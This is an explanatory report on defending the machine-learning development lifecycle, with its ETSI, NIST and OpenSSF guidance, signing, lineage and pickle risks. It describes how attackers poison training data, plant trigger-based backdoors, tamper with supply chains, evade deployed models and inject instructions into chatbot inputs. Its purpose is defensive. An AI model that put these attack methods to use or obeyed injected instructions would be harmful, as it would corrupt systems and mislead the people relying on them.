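# Securing the machine learning development lifecycle against adversarial attacks: which defences to prioritise

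## How machine learning systems are built and where they can be attacked

In machine learning, a program called a model gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect many emails, each labelled as spam or not spam, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then use the model to classify new emails.

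Someone who can add emails to a spam filter's training data can change what the filter learns, while someone who can only send emails can still look for wording that gets past it. Attackers can also tamper with the code, software packages, stored models and automated processes between training and use. An organisation that builds models therefore has many possible defences to choose from, but rarely enough staff to install them all. Much security guidance puts disciplined engineering of the development process before defences inside the model. Whether that is the right order depends on how the process works and what access an attacker needs at each stage.

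### From DevOps to MLSecOps

Machine learning operations (MLOps) grew out of DevOps, a movement in ordinary software development. *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2022) dates that movement to 2008 and 2009. DevOps brought together the people who write software (development) and the people who run it (operations), and automated the steps between writing and running it. Under continuous integration, a server builds and tests each change as soon as a programmer submits it. Under continuous delivery, the changes that pass move towards release with little or no manual handover.

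MLOps, short for machine learning operations, applies the same habits to models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, dates the idea to 2015. Unlike an ordinary program, a model depends on its training data as well as its code, so saving the code is not enough to reproduce it. Teams therefore also keep versions of their datasets, so that they can tell which emails went into which filter. They track experiments, recording the settings, data, code and results of every training run. They store trained models with their records in a central model registry, and they retrain models.

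Retraining is the biggest difference from ordinary software. A spam filter that is never retrained gets worse as spammers change their wording. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, treats continuous training (the automatic retraining and release of models) as a property unique to machine learning systems. Many teams new to machine learning still do every step by hand and release a new version a couple of times a year. Once the process is automated, a schedule, a batch of new data, a fall in accuracy or a shift in the data's statistics can each trigger retraining. A format check stops the run if the incoming data do not have the expected structure, and a quality check compares the new model with the old one before release. But in Google Cloud's design, data that have the expected structure but different statistics are a reason to retrain, because they suggest that the world has changed.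 An attacker who can feed in correctly formatted data could therefore trigger retraining too.

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 white paper from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes how DevOps sped up releases while security remained a checkpoint at the end, and how attackers began to target the new tooling, such as misconfigured cloud services and unvetted open source packages. In response, developers adopted DevSecOps, which moves security checks forward into design, coding and testing, for instance by having the build server scan every package that a program depends on.

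MLSecOps builds security into MLOps, as DevSecOps did for DevOps. (In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the title's term for much the same idea.) Adding security may be harder for MLOps, because many of the people who now build models are data scientists, and OpenSSF reports that on average they know much less about security than software developers do. The parts of MLOps are also more closely connected. Patel and colleagues note that it joins data, training and release into one system, so a single misconfiguration can lead to leaked credentials and poisoned training data.

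### The nine stages

Accounts of the lifecycle divide it differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) gets by with four stages (design, model development, operations and feedback), and *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defences, uses a different four (data processing, training, testing and deployment). OpenSSF has nine. The finer division is more useful for security because it separates the automated steps at which one system hands a file to another. For the spam filter, the nine stages look like this:

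1. Planning and design. The team decides what the filter must do, considers who might attack it and chooses tools and controls.
2. Data engineering. Engineers collect and clean the emails and keep a record of where they came from.
3. Experimentation. Data scientists try out algorithms and settings, and may start from a model that somebody else has already trained.
4. Pipeline development and testing. Engineers turn the successful experiment into a pipeline, an automated sequence that takes in data and code and puts out a tested model.
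5. Continuous integration. A server builds, tests and packages every change to the data scripts, the model code or the pipeline.
6. Continuous delivery or deployment. An automated process moves the packaged model, or the whole pipeline, to the machines that will run it.
7. Continuous training. New emails arrive, and the pipeline runs again to produce, check and release a new version.
8. Model serving. The model answers requests from mail servers, one at a time or in batches.
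9. Monitoring. The team watches for falling accuracy and for drift in the data, and retrains the filter or goes back to an earlier version when something looks wrong.

The stages do not run strictly in numbered order. Continuous integration goes on throughout, continuous training repeats most of the earlier stages, and many stages run in parallel. Each stage takes artefacts (datasets, scripts, packages and weight files) that an earlier stage left in the store. If someone has replaced a file there and nobody checks it, the automation will carry the altered version into production just as it would the original.

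### Attacks, and the access each one needs

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, provides a common vocabulary and taxonomy for attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It excludes ordinary break-ins, which fall under conventional cybersecurity, although attackers can use a break-in to get the access they need for one of these attacks.

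The taxonomy distinguishes six attacker capabilities, which can be grouped into three levels of access for choosing defences. Some attackers have write access to code, stored datasets or model weights. Others lack this access but can contribute data, because the system collects it from users or the open internet. The rest can only query the deployed model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

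To poison a model, an attacker only needs to be able to contribute training data. For example, they can add malicious emails labelled "not spam" to a spam filter's training data so that the trained filter lets similar messages through. Crude poisoning that badly degrades the whole model usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but poisoning aimed at a few inputs is much harder to detect. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. Some malware-collection services let anyone submit files, which the service's own antivirus software then labels.

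A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the input. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An attacker who plants a backdoor through data needs access to the training set and, later, to an input that carries the trigger. An attacker can also plant one with write access to the training code or the weights.

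In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that the developer takes from someone else. In OpenSSF's example, researchers download an altered model from a public model hub, train it further for their own task and end up with a model that misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived this further training. The attacker never has to enter the victim's systems. OpenSSF also counts it as a supply-chain attack when an insider swaps a file of weights inside the organisation, but this requires write access to the organisation's own stores, so it is a different problem for the defender.

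In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a vision model misread them. An attacker who has a copy of the model (a white-box attacker) can calculate which small changes to the input shift the output most. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, has to send queries to find changes that work, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker can also work out the changes on a substitute model they have built, then try them on the real one.

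The remaining attacks extract information about the model or its training data. In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs and uses the answers to build a copy that behaves much like the original. The attacker may want the copy itself or may use it to prepare an evasion attack, since it provides something close to white-box knowledge. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person was among them reveals the diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so one common method is to measure the error on the record and conclude that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like. For example, an attacker might use a face recognition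 model to recover a likeness of someone whose photographs were in the training data.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Stages where the attack enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Ability to contribute data (write access to a dataset also works) | Data engineering; pipeline development and testing; continuous training; monitoring |
| Backdoor | Ability to contribute data and later to supply an input with the trigger; or write access to training code or weights | Data engineering; experimentation; pipeline development and testing; continuous integration, delivery and training |
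| Supply-chain attack | Write access to an artefact at the supplier | Every stage from data engineering to serving |
| Evasion | Ability to query | Serving; monitoring |
| Model extraction | Ability to query | Serving |
| Membership inference | Ability to query | Serving |
| Model inversion | Ability to query | Serving |

The stages follow OpenSSF's mapping. That mapping has no separate entry for backdoors, so the backdoor row draws on its examples of poisoned data, poisoned models and tampered builds. OpenSSF also lists every threat under planning and design, because omissions at that stage allow attacks later. For example, a team that designs its prediction service without a query limit makes extraction easier.

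A common, simpler scheme, used by Zhang and colleagues, puts poisoning at the training phase and adversarial examples (the altered inputs of an evasion attack) at the point where the deployed model gives its answers. This is right as a first approximation but omits other attacks. Poisoning the test dataset leaves the training data clean but lets a bad model pass its checks. In another of OpenSSF's examples, an insider edits a configuration file to change the mix of two data sources from 50/50 to 70/30 in favour of the less trustworthy one. Every record is unaltered and acceptable on its own, so the usual data checks may find nothing. Attackers can also undermine monitoring by sending odd but harmless inputs that set off alarms, until staff stop paying attention to alarms.

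Large language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably distinguish between them. The attacker only needs to query the model, or to edit a web page or document that the system will later fetch.

### Three families of defence

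Pipeline controls protect artefacts and the process that makes them. Access limits determine who may change a dataset or release a model, and version tracking lets a team see what changed and restore an earlier version. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that stops matching if anyone alters the file after signing. OpenSSF warns that signatures help only when somebody verifies them and checks that they come from the right source. It also matches named tools to the lifecycle stages. An approval gate holds a model back until it has passed automated tests and a person has reviewed it. Most of these controls come from ordinary software security. They are most relevant to attackers who need write access, since evasion, extraction, membership inference and inversion can succeed without changing any artefact.

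Model-level defences change the training data, the training method or the model itself. *Landseer* pairs adversarial robustness with the risk of evasion, robustness to outliers with poisoning, and differential privacy with leaks of training data. Developers usually pursue adversarial robustness through adversarial training, in which they generate evasion-style inputs while the model trains and add them to the data with their correct labels. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the model. It counters membership inference but not extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. Removing suspicious examples before training is also a model-level defence, even though it happens early in the pipeline. Adversarial training takes extra computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and differential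 privacy can also reduce accuracy.

System-level controls surround the deployed model without changing it, and include limits on queries, checks on inputs and human review of doubtful decisions. Query limits make extraction slower and more expensive, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that a motivated attacker with enough resources can get round them. They also point to the broader approach of treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a manipulated output can do little damage. For example, a spam filter that an attacker has fooled does less harm if it moves suspect mail to a folder than if it deletes it.

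## What it means to call MLOps a foundational defence

People who recommend starting with MLOps usually argue that it is the foundation for the other defences. This claim can mean several things, some of which are much easier to support than others.

### What the guidance recommends

In *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, a handbook for security professionals, Sotiropoulos (2024) begins his defences against data poisoning with ordinary security measures, including encryption, least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its task requires), and hashing or signing the data so that later changes can be detected. He thinks these measures help "to a degree", and that teams should combine them into one system with automated tracking, approvals, monitoring and alerts. MLOps platforms such as MLflow, Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning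 already provide some parts of such a system, including a history of changes to the data.

Suppose an attacker steals a data engineer's password and relabels 500 malicious emails in the spam filter's training data as "not spam". Least privilege does not stop this, because the engineer's account has permission to edit labels. But the platform saves the edited dataset as a new version, an alert flags an unusually large change, and an approval gate holds back the retrained filter until somebody has reviewed the change. Any one of these measures would be easy to miss or get round without the others.

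In the same chapter, Sotiropoulos also recommends adversarial robustness defences, which belong to the model-level family. He considers MLOps an invaluable platform for good governance, but one that has lacked the mature emphasis on security that DevSecOps brought to DevOps. He calls MLSecOps, not MLOps, a "fundamental enabler of AI security". A team that installs an MLOps platform but leaves everyone with administrator rights has therefore not followed his advice.

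The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises, gives more formal recommendations in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard does not use the term MLOps, but several provisions describe what an MLOps platform does. The table shows three of these, followed by one about how the system behaves under attack.

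| Provision | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-2 | Everyone who builds or runs the system, or controls its data, has processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure its assets | Requirement |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Those who run the system can restore a known good state | Recommendation |
| 5.2.2-3 | Developers create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls for separation and least privilege | Requirement |
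| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Requirement |

Provision 5.2.1-2 treats tracking AI assets as part of broader software security, and as more necessary because those assets are complex. For the spam filter, this would mean tracking the emails and the weights as well as the code. Provision 5.2.2-3 keeps non-public training data inside the training and development environments, so that a break-in at the mail server does not also expose the filter's training emails.

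ETSI requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, but only recommends that they make sure they can restore a known good state. An operator could therefore meet the requirement and still have no clean copy of last month's filter. Provision 5.1.2-2 is also a requirement, but it doesn't specify a method, so a team could try to meet it with adversarial training, input checks, or limits on the effects of a wrong answer.

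Cyber security agencies from eight countries make similar recommendations in joint guidance on AI supply chains, last updated in March 2026. They recommend hashes and signatures for data and models, file formats that cannot carry executable code, and a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. They also recommend adversarial training and monitoring of inputs and outputs. The agencies do not rank these measures, and they expect each organisation to set its priorities from its own risk assessment.

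The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources and contributors. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies and on a UK government code of practice. Sotiropoulos bases his design method on the same guidelines. The UK government then commissioned him, as a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which it planned to submit to ETSI for the standard's supporting guide. Britain's agency also co-signed the eight-country guidance. In announcing the standard, ETSI (2026) credits the expertise of governments, international organisations and the security and AI communities. The standard is therefore good evidence of what a connected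 group of experts agrees on, but it does not measure which defences work best.

### Three meanings of "foundational"

Calling MLOps a foundational defence may mean that a team should build it before other defences (priority), that other defences do not work properly without it (dependence), or that a team with good MLOps needs no other defences (sufficiency).

In security, the defence to put in place first can be different from the one that other defences depend on. Priority and dependence are easy to confuse because the foundations of a house are built first and also hold up the walls. A team might set a query limit on its first day because that takes ten minutes, although no other defence relies on it. A team might also know that adversarial training relies on correct labels, but decide that its labels are safe enough for now and that evasion is more urgent.

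Dependence has the best support in the guidance. Sotiropoulos's word "enabler" suggests it, and ETSI gives an example. Developers who use public training data have to document where it came from, and the standard recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a website served poisoned pages during a certain week, developers without this record would have no good way to check whether they collected data from it that week. The eight agencies give another example. A team can detect a poisoned or drifting model by comparing its live results with those on a reference dataset, but the comparison is useless if an attacker has poisoned the reference data too.

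Each case shows that one defence relies on one record or file, which is not enough to establish that every defence relies on the whole of MLOps. A query limit, for example, works just as well on a model that someone trained on a laptop and copied to the server by hand.

The sources give less support for putting MLOps first. The ETSI standard groups its provisions by phase of a system's life and does not rank them. Even read as a timetable, it would put the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, in the design phase, before version control and separate environments, in the development phase. Sotiropoulos presents ordinary controls before robustness defences when he discusses poisoning, but this is not necessarily the order in which to implement them. Help Net Security's review of his book, *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, reports an argument for embedding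 security in development and operations because it cannot be added later. That argument supports starting early on adversarial training as much as on access limits. NIST comes closer to supporting priority, since it assumes that an organisation already has a baseline of ordinary controls when it turns to AI.

None of the documents supports treating MLOps as a sufficient defence. Sotiropoulos finds ordinary controls very effective at protecting the environment and artefacts of an AI system, but not at protecting the logic inside the model. ETSI has provisions on tracking and access, but it also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. The eight agencies recommend defence in depth, which means using several layers of defence so that one can fail without the whole system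 failing.

### The argument in four premises

The case for putting pipeline controls first is rarely set out in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Many attacks on machine learning systems need access to the pipeline.
2. Ordinary security controls deny attackers that access, or reveal that they have used it.
3. Model-level defences depend on trustworthy data and records.
4. Pipeline controls give more protection for their cost than the alternatives.

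The first two claims together would show that pipeline controls are useful. The third is the dependence claim. Only the fourth gives a reason to fund pipeline controls before anything else, and it is the hardest to establish.

#### Do many attacks need access to the pipeline?

Poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks work through something that the pipeline consumes or produces. But evasion and information-extraction attacks need only queries to a deployed model, and Sotiropoulos acknowledges that adversaries will not always have access to the development process. The premise also relies on a loose sense of "access". A spammer who marks their own messages as "not spam" in a free email account may be contributing to the training data without having broken into anything.

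Counting types of attack cannot show whether MLOps is a foundational defence, because one type may cause most of the harm. A record of real attacks would help if it showed how each attacker got in and what harm followed. But such records could make pipeline attacks look more common than they are, because a stolen password often leaves a trace in a login record, while a cleverly worded email that gets past a filter may leave nothing that anybody recognises as an attack.

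#### Do ordinary controls deny or reveal that access?

Access controls and version history can work well against intruders. If only two engineers can edit the training labels, an attacker has to compromise one of two accounts instead of one of two hundred, and the version history will show the edit.

These controls work much less well against harmful data that arrives by a permitted route. The eight agencies point out that hashes and signatures only check a file against its source, so they do not reveal changes made before the supplier published it. A poisoned public dataset can therefore have a valid signature. ETSI expects that developers who use public data will discover poisoning after training, if at all. Sotiropoulos describes attackers who use packages, pre-trained models and public datasets to reach a model without direct access to the development environment. His remedies include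 a private package repository and vulnerability scanning as well as MLOps. However, Patel and colleagues judge standard malware detection insufficient for MLOps systems because attackers adapt their methods to the defences they expect.

An organisation could test this premise by hiring people to attack two copies of the same pipeline, one with the controls and one without. Both groups of attackers would need the same goal and starting access. The organisation should count the attacks that the controls blocked separately from those they only detected. It should also record how long each detection took, because an alert that arrives before release can prevent the harm rather than just help with the clean-up.

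#### Do model-level defences depend on trustworthy data and records?

Adversarial training, for example, depends on both the training labels and the stored weights being protected from tampering. It needs correct labels for the altered inputs, so if an attacker has already changed some of the labels, it will train the model to give the attacker's answer for the altered inputs as well. An attacker who can overwrite stored weights can wait until the hardened model has passed its tests, then replace it with an ordinary one.

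However, some model-level defences exist because developers cannot trust their data. In an ensemble method, a team trains several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and compares their answers. If one model learned from poisoned data, it may disagree with the others, showing the team which data to inspect. The method still depends on unaltered code and an accurate record of which data went into which model. So the premise is more plausible for records, code and finished models than for the training data as a whole.

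MLOps controls also depend on model-level defences. An approval gate can only stop a poisoned model if one of its tests detects the poison, and ordinary accuracy tests often miss poisoning aimed at a few inputs. The gate then needs a specialised detection method, which in turn relies on the gate to keep flagged models out of production. Researchers could measure how much a model-level defence depends on its labels and reference set by running it with everything intact, then with altered labels, then with a corrupted reference set, and comparing how much protection remains.

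#### Do pipeline controls give more protection for their cost?

There are good reasons to think they often do. The same access limits protect data, code and weights, and they do not reduce the spam filter's accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually does. Many organisations also already have tools for access control and version tracking, and only need to extend them to their models.

Which defence to prioritise depends on the organisation's starting point and on the threat. A company with a working DevSecOps team may be able to protect its model registry in a few days. Three data scientists who do everything by hand would first have to set up a platform and learn to run it, so a query limit or a human check on doubtful decisions may give them far more protection for the effort. Against an attacker who never touches the pipeline, even a pipeline control that is easy to add may give almost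 no protection.

ETSI leaves the calculation to operators, who have to choose controls that fit their own risk tolerance, weighing implementation cost among other considerations. To support a general ranking, studies would have to compare the expected loss each control prevents with its full cost, including staff time, on the same system and against the same attackers. They would also have to cover several kinds of organisation, since a result from a large bank might not hold for a small charity.

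### An outsider who can only send queries

Sotiropoulos uses an imaginary border control service to show that ordinary security does not prevent every attack. The service uses an image recognition model to detect aeroplanes and alert the authorities to attempted intrusions. Its developers have hardened the service, so criminals cannot break in and tamper with the model to escape detection. But they can still try an evasion attack to stop the model from recognising an aeroplane.

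The pipeline provisions in the ETSI standard do little against this attack because it doesn't depend on tampering with the model. The developers have tracked and authenticated every asset, the model on the server is exactly the one they approved, and no intruder has entered their separate development environment. If they notice the attack and restore a known good state, they get back the same model with the same weakness, because "known good" here only means that nobody has tampered with the model.

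The relevant provision is 5.1.2-2, on withstanding adversarial attacks. Sotiropoulos recommends layering defences against evasion, such as combining input preprocessing with adversarial training. If evasion is the main threat to the border service and its pipeline is already reasonably safe, the next funding should probably go to these defences rather than to more signing.

A weaker version of the dependence claim is still true. The developers will have to train a more robust model, check that it still recognises ordinary aeroplanes and release it without breaking the service, and a good pipeline makes this work faster and safer. Limiting access to the weights also denies the attacker the advantages of a white-box attack, but black-box methods need so few queries that keeping the weights secret does little more than delay an attack.

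### A team with no training pipeline

Many organisations that use AI never train a model. In one scenario in the UK implementation guide, an organisation builds a chatbot on a large language model hosted by an outside company. It reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a local council whose chatbot advises on and handles planning applications.

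The council does not have the model's training data or weights. It cannot sign the weights, retrain the model or separate the environment in which somebody else developed it. Sotiropoulos notes that his defences against model tampering rely heavily on the defender having full control of model development. The council controls none of it. The UK guide allows organisations in this position to set aside provisions that do not apply to the type of model they use.

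The council's remaining work is a mixture of ordinary security and purchasing. Under the ETSI standard, it would have to assess the provider's security, run its own evaluations on the model before using it, and give the chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems. Limiting permissions may matter most, because if a resident hides instructions for the chatbot in a planning document, a chatbot that can only read applications will do less damage than one that can approve them.

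Some MLOps practices still apply. The council can keep versions of its system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and log every change, as the standard recommends to developers. It can then restore an earlier prompt if someone tampers with the current one. But if the provider replaces the model, the council can return to the old version only if the provider still offers it. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers support their customers through such changes by offering early access to new versions or APIs that let customers choose a version.

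Pipeline controls still matter to the chatbot's safety, because a poisoned or altered model would affect every customer of the provider. But the provider has to install them. For the council, starting with the pipeline means choosing its supplier carefully, and the first controls it can build itself are those around the model.

### If MLOps includes serving and monitoring

The border service and the council chatbot both count against MLOps if it means only a protected training and release pipeline. Many definitions are wider. In his book, Sotiropoulos describes MLOps as running from data preparation and training to deployment and monitoring. In the UK guide, he defines it as practices and tools for deploying, monitoring and maintaining models in production, which leaves out training. Under the UK guide's definition, the council might have an MLOps system after all, consisting of the servers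 that run its chatbot, the logs of its conversations and the process for updating it.

The ETSI standard includes controls at this end of the lifecycle. Developers who offer an API to outsiders must apply controls against attacks that come through it, such as rate limits. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends analysing those logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, so an operator could comply without doing so. A later ETSI specification extends such controls to the computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), these platforms should detect attacks on models in use and store AI-related logs securely for investigation.

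With these controls included, MLOps offers some protection against the outsider at the border. If the attacker has to send 900 slightly different images from one account, a rate limit will slow the search and the log will contain an unusual series of near-identical requests. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts will be harder to spot. One who works out the changes on a substitute model may send only a single image, and monitoring will then help only if it flags an image that the model has accepted as normal.

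The wider definition therefore makes the claim that MLOps is foundational easier to defend, but less useful for deciding what to do. It counts pipeline controls and many system-level controls as MLOps, and could also include adversarial training if that runs as an automated step in the pipeline. Two teams could both say they had started with MLOps even if one spent its whole budget on query limits, which would not stop an insider from swapping the weights, and the other spent its whole budget on signing model files, which would not stop an evasion attack.

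## Protecting the integrity and provenance of data, code and models

How much protection a pipeline control gives depends on what it records, at what point, and who looks at the record afterwards.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different one, and a good function makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. An engineer who recorded the digest of last month's training emails can hash today's copy and compare the two digests. If they match, the emails have not changed.

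This fails if the attacker can replace the stored digest along with the file. A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An attacker who alters the file can compute a new digest but cannot sign it without the private key. The person checking still has to know whose public key it is. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) lists eight ways signing can fail. Most are ordinary mistakes, such as using the wrong key, letting a key expire or leaving the public key where users cannot find it.

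Datasets and models usually consist of many files, so teams list each file with its digest in a manifest, then sign the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that can cover weights, configuration, datasets and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) with one signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, supports this approach in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) because separate signatures for each file can become inconsistent with one another, and a manifest still lets users check only the files they need.

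An attacker can tamper with any file that the manifest leaves out. Teams often sign the weights but keep editing the templates, which add text around a user's input before it reaches the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past this partial signing. The attack fails if the defender signs the whole release, including the templates, and verifies all of it when the model runs.

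### Records of how an artefact was made

A manifest specifies exactly what the files contain but may not record where they came from. A lineage record links each artefact to the data, code and settings that produced it.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping the history of data in a signed, append-only ledger. People can add entries but cannot edit old ones, so no single person can alter the data unnoticed. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and even a cropped image gets a new entry noting the change.

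A build attestation is a signed statement about one run of an automated process. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an attestation under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, should include the identity of the build system, its instructions and parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of everything the build depended on. For the spam filter, the attestation might state that the company's build server ran a particular training script on the dataset, and give the digests of the dataset and the resulting weights. The build server should sign the attestation itself. Otherwise a data scientist could train an altered model on a laptop and claim that it came from the approved pipeline.

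A bill of materials lists the components of a finished product, such as its software packages, its datasets and any pre-trained model it started from. It is most useful when someone discloses a flaw in one of them. A company with 40 models can then search their lists for the faulty package instead of asking the team behind each model.

Each of these records is a claim by whoever signed it. CoSAI recommends that users decide which signers they trust and for what, then check the signature, and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false claim.

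### Approval gates, separated environments and rollback

Signed records protect the pipeline only if some step checks for them and stops when they are missing. A model registry with an approval gate is a natural place for that check. The registry can reject any model that lacks a valid signature or an attestation from the build server before the usual tests and human review begin. The same gate can enforce other rules, such as a ban on risky file formats.

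Separating environments makes the gate harder to bypass. If the account that trains models cannot release them, and the serving machines can only read from the registry, an intruder with a data scientist's password can produce a bad model but needs a second account to release it. The signing keys should also be out of the intruder's reach, because anyone who breaks into a training machine that stores a key can use it to sign anything.

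Rollback means returning to an earlier version that the team has reason to trust. The team needs to have kept the old weights, along with the configuration and code they run with, and a lineage record that shows how far back to go to reach a clean version. If poison entered the data in March and nobody noticed until June, restoring the May version does not remove it.

Keeping old versions also creates a security risk. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can replace the current model with an older one that has a known weakness. The old model's signature is genuine, so it will pass a check that verifies only the signer. The check therefore also has to compare the model's name and version with the expected ones, and a team that rolls back on purpose has to change the expected version first.

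### Model files that run code when loaded

Some model files can run an attacker's code when someone loads them. Python programs commonly save objects in a format called pickle, which for years was the usual way to save models built with PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function with given arguments. An attacker can add an instruction that calls an operating system command, which Python then runs with all the permissions of the person or program loading the file. Testing the model's accuracy does not protect against this, because the tester has to load the file first.

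Weights-only formats such as safetensors remove this risk because the files contain no instructions to execute. A header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The code that defines the model's structure comes from elsewhere, and it can still be malicious if a user downloads it from the same untrusted source. A backdoor can also survive the change of format, because it is in the weights themselves.

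The alternative is to keep the old formats and scan for harmful files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) applied a set of pattern-matching rules to model-sharing platforms, and 6.98% of the repositories on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, triggered at least one. But more than four fifths of those matches were for a 3D graphics file format, which is no sign of malware. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) analysed how 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from the same hub behaved when run, and flagged 23 as suspicious. Harmful files seem to be rare, which makes them hard to find among false alarms, and a team that accepts only weights-only files does not have to look for them.

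### One model from collection to deployment

Suppose that a company builds its spam filter by further training a language model from a public hub. The artefacts change hands six times.

1. Mail servers to data store. The collection script hashes each email as it arrives and signs a manifest of the batch. The labelling software verifies the manifest before it opens the emails. This catches anyone who edits, adds or removes emails in storage.
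2. Labelling to training. Labels change the dataset, so the labelling software writes a new manifest that includes the digest of the old one, and the labeller signs it. The training pipeline verifies both. This catches an intruder who writes new labels straight into storage, but not one who has stolen the labeller's key.
3. Model hub to experimentation. The publisher of the pre-trained model has signed its files. The company's download tool checks the signature against the publisher's identity and refuses pickle files. This catches a hub, or someone who has broken into it, altering the model.
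4. Code store to build server. Programmers sign their changes, and the team keeps a list of digests for the outside packages it has approved. The build server checks both. This catches a change submitted under a colleague's name and a package that its supplier's attacker has replaced since approval.
5. Training to registry. The build server signs a manifest of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and templates, together with an attestation of how it made them. The registry verifies these before it accepts the model. This catches an insider who swaps the weights between training and upload.
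6. Registry to serving. The person who approves the release signs the approved version's digest. Each serving machine hashes its copy before loading it and compares the result. This catches a swap in storage or on the network, including a swap for an older version.

The NSA guidance says that if the training database fails its certificate check at the second hand-over, the team should abort the training run and audit the whole database. CoSAI recommends that producers sign a model as early as possible and that users verify it as late as possible, ideally just before loading it into memory, because nobody is checking for tampering before signing or after verification.

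In practice the last check is often missing. Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, and found that when it downloads a model from ordinary cloud storage or a hub, it serves the model without checking it. The extra time is a poor reason to skip the check. Hashing a 140 GB artefact, about the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters, added less than 0.1% to the time when done during the download. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read all the data from disk again. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time does not grow with the size of the model.

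Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe, which would refuse to start the model if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. Someone who can replace the weights in storage can usually delete the signature beside them, so a system that accepts unsigned models gives no protection. The strict rule does let the same attacker keep the filter from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, and for most systems an outage is probably better than running an attacker's model. A company that would lose all its email during the outage might keep a verified copy of the model on the serving machine.

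### Data poisoned before the manifest

Suppose that a spammer opens 50 free email accounts a week before the company collects its data, sends messages between them and marks them all as "not spam". The collection script hashes the messages as they arrived. The company takes its labels from users' own markings, so the labeller signs the spammer's labels. The training pipeline verifies both manifests, the build server attests that it trained on this dataset, and the registry accepts the model because it does well on ordinary test emails. Finally, each serving machine confirms that it has received the approved model. All six checks have worked correctly, but the filter still lets the spammer's messages through.

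There was no tampering to detect. As Kliukovkin puts it, a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". CoSAI warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which producers still have to test. Hashing the emails sooner would not help either, because the spammer wrote them.

Once somebody suspects the 50 accounts, the company can remove the spammer's messages, find every version of the filter that learned from them, and retrain, provided the lineage record includes each email's sender and date.

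### Poisoning web-scale datasets

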